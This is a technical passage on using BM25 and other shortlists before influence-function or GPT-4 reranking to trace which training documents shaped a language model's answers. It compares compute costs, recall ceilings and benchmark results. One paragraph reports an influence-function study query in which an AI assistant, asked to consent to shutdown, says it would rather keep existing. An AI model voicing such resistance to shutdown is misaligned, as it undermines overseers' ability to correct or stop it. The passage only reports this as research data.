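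*Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) describes a typical version of this design for searching biology papers. BM25 and an embedding search each propose articles, and a slower model reranks the merged list. The researchers tune the first stage for recall on long lists and judge the reranker by MRR on short ones. The reranker can move a correct article from near the bottom of the shortlist to the top, but it can't recover one that the first stage left out. The final ranking combines the reranker's order with the original order, so an article that ranked highly in the first stage keeps some of its advantage.

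### What a shortlist saves

Yu and colleagues' job to compute EK-FAC scores for 5,000 documents and 200 queries took about 39 hours on one A100 graphics processor. That time also covers two simpler gradient methods and a second loss, so EK-FAC alone would be faster. Extrapolating from smaller runs, they estimate that BM25 would take about 6 seconds on an ordinary processor for the same documents and queries. Every additional 1,000 documents adds 7.7 hours to the full gradient job, so a million documents would take about 320 days on the same A100.

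Most of this time goes into computing each document's gradient and comparing it with the queries, and a shortlist mainly reduces that part. With 2,500 documents, estimating the Hessian took 174 of the job's 1,286 minutes.

How much it saves depends on the number of queries, because each query has its own shortlist. With $N$ documents, $m$ queries and $K$ candidates per query, the number of document gradients to compute is

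$$\text{gradients}\le\min(N,\;mK).$$

In the experiment above, 200 shortlists of 100 candidates would have 20,000 places in total, enough to include all 5,000 documents. The shortlists might then save comparisons but no gradient computations. For a single query over the 365 million passages of C4, a shortlist of 10,000 would avoid more than 99.99% of the gradient computations.

### The recall ceiling

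A reranker can return only documents that are in the shortlist. Let $P$ be the wanted documents, $S$ the shortlist and $R$ the documents that the reranker returns. Since $R$ is part of $S$,

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|R\cap P|}{|P|}\;\le\;\frac{|S\cap P|}{|P|}.$$

If the shortlist contains six of the ten wanted documents, even a perfect reranker has a recall of only 60%. A reranker that keeps five of those six has a recall of 50%.

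MRR has a different ceiling, which is the share of queries with at least one proponent in the shortlist, because a perfect reranker would score 1 on those queries and 0 on the rest. In the TrackStar experiments, perfect reranking of BM25's top ten would have raised its MRR from 0.592 to 0.773 on the Wikipedia sentences and from 0.687 to 0.845 on C4. A user who wants one good source could gain a fair amount from a better reranker, even with a very short list.

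These ceilings apply to whatever the user counts as a wanted document, whether it states the fact or caused the model's answer.

### Filtering before computing influence functions

Grosse, Bae and colleagues faced the compute problem at a much larger scale in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), where they used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Computing gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining the model, and a simple implementation would have had to repeat this for every query.

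Their first remedy was to filter the corpus with TF-IDF, the family of word-matching formulas to which BM25 belongs. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query and computed influence only for those. Their formula is a simplified BM25 that records whether a token appears in a sequence but not how often:

$$\frac{(k_1+1)\,e}{k_1+e},\qquad e=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the token appears}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

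This fraction is 1 when the token appears and 0 when it doesn't, whatever the value of $k_1$. The score is therefore the sum of the matching tokens' inverse document frequencies. The formula doesn't adjust for length, which is reasonable because every training sequence was 512 tokens long.

Grosse and colleagues found some meaningful sequences by shortlisting on word overlap, but they warn that the filter "significantly biases the results". If two queries lead to different influential sequences, the difference could come from the model or from the word matching. The filter also hides cases where the model generalises from text related to the query in meaning but sharing few of its tokens.

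As an alternative to filtering, they tried query batching. A training sequence's gradient is the same for every query, so they computed it once and compared it with many queries at a time. Full query gradients would have taken too much memory, so they stored compressed versions, which changed the scores very little. TrackStar also searches without a filter, but it compresses and stores the training gradients.

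Filtering by word overlap could discard influential sequences, as one query from Grosse and colleagues shows. In the query, an AI assistant is asked to consent to being shut down and replies that it would rather continue existing and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence in the unfiltered search was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, counts down to ignition while the crew prepare to leave him. Another influential sequence was about a man close to death in a desert. The researchers describe these sequences as sharing a theme with the query but few of its tokens.

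For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of tokens with the query, but their subjects had little or nothing to do with it. One concerned a political crisis in Israel and included the phrase "no right to continue existing". A word filter would probably discard less of what influenced the small model than of what influenced the large one.

However, the filter didn't remove every thematic match. The top sequence from the filtered data was an imagined conversation between the organs of someone with a chronic illness, which has the same theme of struggling to go on. The assistant's reply is several sentences long, so a sequence has many chances to match some of its words. A factual query has only a few words, so a filter based on it would be stricter.

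On the other hand, text that influences a factual answer may be more likely to contain the query's words. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", Grosse and colleagues show an influential sequence about Washington's Thanksgiving proclamations. It contains "President George Washington" and "The United States", so it would have a good chance of passing the filter. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate something else, but it is consistent with the many name matches in TrackStar's results.

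### FASTTRACK: a language model as the reranker

Chen and colleagues designed FASTTRACK to find text that supports a fact. It prepares the corpus once, before any queries arrive. It groups the training examples by embedding similarity and splits large groups until each has at most about 100 members. GPT-4 then writes five to ten keywords for each group.

When a query arrives, FASTTRACK selects the groups whose keywords roughly match it. The shortlist depends on word overlap, as in BM25, but FASTTRACK compares the query with each group's keywords instead of with each document. GPT-4 then reads the candidates in batches of 15 and gives each a 1 if it supports the fact or a 0 if it doesn't. Without the shortlist, judging a corpus of 10,000 examples would take 667 calls to GPT-4 for every query.

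The table compares the methods on 100 queries from each of two datasets, with 10,000 candidates in each. VitaminC consists of claims and evidence from revisions to Wikipedia, so it contains sentences that contradict each other. The last row shows the results of using the real shortlist with a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Method | FTRACE-TREx: precision | Recall | F1 | VitaminC: precision | Recall | F1 |
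|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| Embeddings | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| BM25 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FASTTRACK | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| FASTTRACK with a perfect judge | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

FASTTRACK's F1 is 80% higher than BM25's on FTRACE-TREx and 65% higher on VitaminC. Chen and colleagues report an improvement of more than 100% in the abstract, but these scores don't support that. FASTTRACK ran 33 times faster than TracIn on the 100 queries. BM25 must be faster than both, since it calls no language model and computes no gradients.

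Part of FASTTRACK's gain over BM25 on FTRACE-TREx comes from being able to vary how many examples it returns. It can return five for one query and 100 for another. BM25 is scored on its top 25 results for every query, so its precision can't exceed 0.2 on a query with five proponents. Choosing BM25's cutoff separately for each query might close some of the gap.

The last row shows where FASTTRACK loses proponents. The shortlist misses 17% of them on FTRACE-TREx, and GPT-4 rejects about another 14%. The shortlist's recall was 0.65 when Chen and colleagues grouped the corpus once, and 0.83 when they combined three different groupings. Reranking BM25's top 25 results would give a recall of at most 0.52. A longer BM25 list would raise that limit, but the experiment didn't test BM25 followed by the same judge, so we can't tell whether the keyword groups are a better first stage than BM25, or how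 much of the gain comes from GPT-4 alone.

FASTTRACK's keyword groups may be less sensitive to rewording than BM25. When an automatic paraphraser rewrote the FTRACE-TREx queries, the recall of BM25's top 25 fell from 0.52 to 0.42, while FASTTRACK's scores stayed the same. In the TrackStar experiments, rewording the templates did not lower BM25's scores. An automatic paraphraser may change names as well as the rest of the sentence, which could explain why BM25 did worse only on the FTRACE-TREx queries.

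### Conflicting and outdated statements

VitaminC suits methods that judge whether a sentence supports a claim, because sentences that do and sentences that don't can be almost identical. One claim is that Alloy Digital's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month. BM25's top result gives the figure as 221 million, which supports the claim, but its next result gives 95 million, which contradicts it. BM25 can't tell which result supports the claim because it can't compare numbers. FASTTRACK had a precision of 0.88 on this dataset. Its F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.88 when the corpus grew from 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

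Chen and colleagues report no TracIn score on VitaminC because TracIn's gradients are comparable only if queries and documents have the same question-and-answer format, which they found difficult to create for this dataset.

GPT-4 still made mistakes with dates. For a claim that the Indian state of Kerala had more than 20 confirmed COVID-19 cases by 14 March 2020, it accepted a report of 182 cases on 28 March, on the grounds that there must already have been more than 20 two weeks earlier. That doesn't follow, and the prompt included a worked example in which evidence from the wrong date was rejected. FASTTRACK could therefore return a statement from an earlier or later date as support for a claim about a particular day.

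FASTTRACK measures whether a passage supports an answer. It never uses the model whose answer it is meant to explain, so it can't show whether the passage influenced that model, however good its judgements are. If the model's training data included both figures for Alloy Digital, FASTTRACK returns the one that supports the model's answer, whether or not the model learned anything from it. A perfect version would return exactly the annotated proponents on FTRACE-TREx, but deleting those had little effect in the removal test by Yu and colleagues.

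### Gradients as the reranker

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) rerank a BM25 shortlist with gradients in *Select or Project?*, though their task isn't fact tracing. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 988 prompt-response pairs from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. For each paraphrase, they used BM25 to shortlist five of the original pairs, then chose the one whose gradient had the highest cosine similarity with the paraphrase's. The shortlist reduced the number of gradient comparisons by more than 99%.

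The right pair was always among the five candidates, and the gradients identified it 99.3% of the time. In a harder version, where the model wrote its own response to the paraphrased prompt, accuracy fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Using gradients from only one type of component raised accuracy to about 26% at best.

Neither result measures a gain over BM25. BM25 may already have ranked the right pair first for almost every paraphrase, leaving the gradients little to improve. On the model's own responses, the gradient ranking was almost random, so reranking made the list worse if BM25 had put the right pair first more than about a fifth of the time. The low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the pair with the original prompt isn't necessarily the one that most influenced the model's response. Hinterleitner and colleagues present their test as a minimum requirement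 for a gradient method, not as proof that it finds causes.

The FTRACE-TREx results are also discouraging, because TracIn did worse than BM25 on candidate sets that included BM25's top 100. Reranking BM25's list with TracIn would therefore probably lower the MRR. Adding the two scores raised the MRR slightly, so if gradients help, combining them with BM25's ranking seems safer than replacing it.

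The best case for reranking comes from Yu and colleagues' experiment with invented functions. With 50 documents per function and an equal number of distractors, BM25's recall was 0.89, while EK-FAC with the log-odds loss and top-ten token scores reached 1.00. BM25 generally ranked the relevant documents it missed above most of the unrelated ones, so a somewhat longer shortlist would probably include them, and this version of EK-FAC could then move them up. This is an inference, because EK-FAC scored the whole corpus in that experiment rather than a shortlist.

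An accurate influence score could also make a ranking worse by the usual labels. Grosse and colleagues found that influence falls almost to zero when a training sequence has the key phrases in the opposite order from the query, so "Warsaw is the birthplace of Marie Curie" may have little influence on a model's completion of "Marie Curie was born in". BM25 ignores word order and would keep the sentence near the top. A reranker based on influence would move it down, even though a benchmark would label it as correct.

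### How many influential documents would a shortlist miss?

The most direct evidence is the swapped-answer test of Jiao and colleagues, in which BM25's top 50 contained at most 31% of the examples from which the model had learned its false answers. Reranking those 50 could not have matched gradient cosine, which found at least 49% when it searched the full training set. The test is particularly hard for word matching, though, because most of the examples were about a different subject from the query.

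For real facts, the removal test gives a rough bound. The largest selections of BM25 and the best version of EK-FAC each had 11,522 examples, the same as the number of proponents. BM25's contained 76% of the proponents, or about 8,757, and 2,765 other examples, while EK-FAC's contained 28%, or about 3,226. The two selections can share at most

$$3{,}226+2{,}765=5{,}991$$

examples, or 52% of either one. At least 48% of EK-FAC's selection would therefore have been missing from a BM25 shortlist of the same size. (The percentages are averages over facts, so the bound is approximate.)

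Some of the missing examples may not have mattered to the model, but the accuracy figures suggest that many did. Deleting BM25's selection lowered accuracy about a third as much as deleting EK-FAC's, and deleting only the examples a reranker picked from BM25's selection would normally lower it no further. So on this benchmark, a reranker limited to BM25's top 230 or so per fact probably couldn't come close to an unrestricted EK-FAC search.

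A longer shortlist would recover some of the missing examples, because many of them share at least one word with the query. About 15% of the sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues' influence functions ranked highest contained neither of the names in the fact. For TrackStar, the share was roughly a fifth. No one retrained a model without just those documents, so we can only infer from the gradient methods' rankings that they influenced the answers.

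But a sentence can share a word with the query and still miss the shortlist. If 50,000 sentences have only the word "Dutch" in common with the query about van Mander, a shortlist of 10,000 can include at most a fifth of them. Sentences that teach a model how people's names relate to their languages could easily fall below the cutoff.

An embedding search could add candidates that are close to the query in meaning, as in the biology pipeline. Researchers could measure how much a word filter loses by running EK-FAC over an entire training set, counting how many of its highest-ranked documents BM25 would have included in shortlists of different lengths, and retraining the model without the documents BM25 would have missed.
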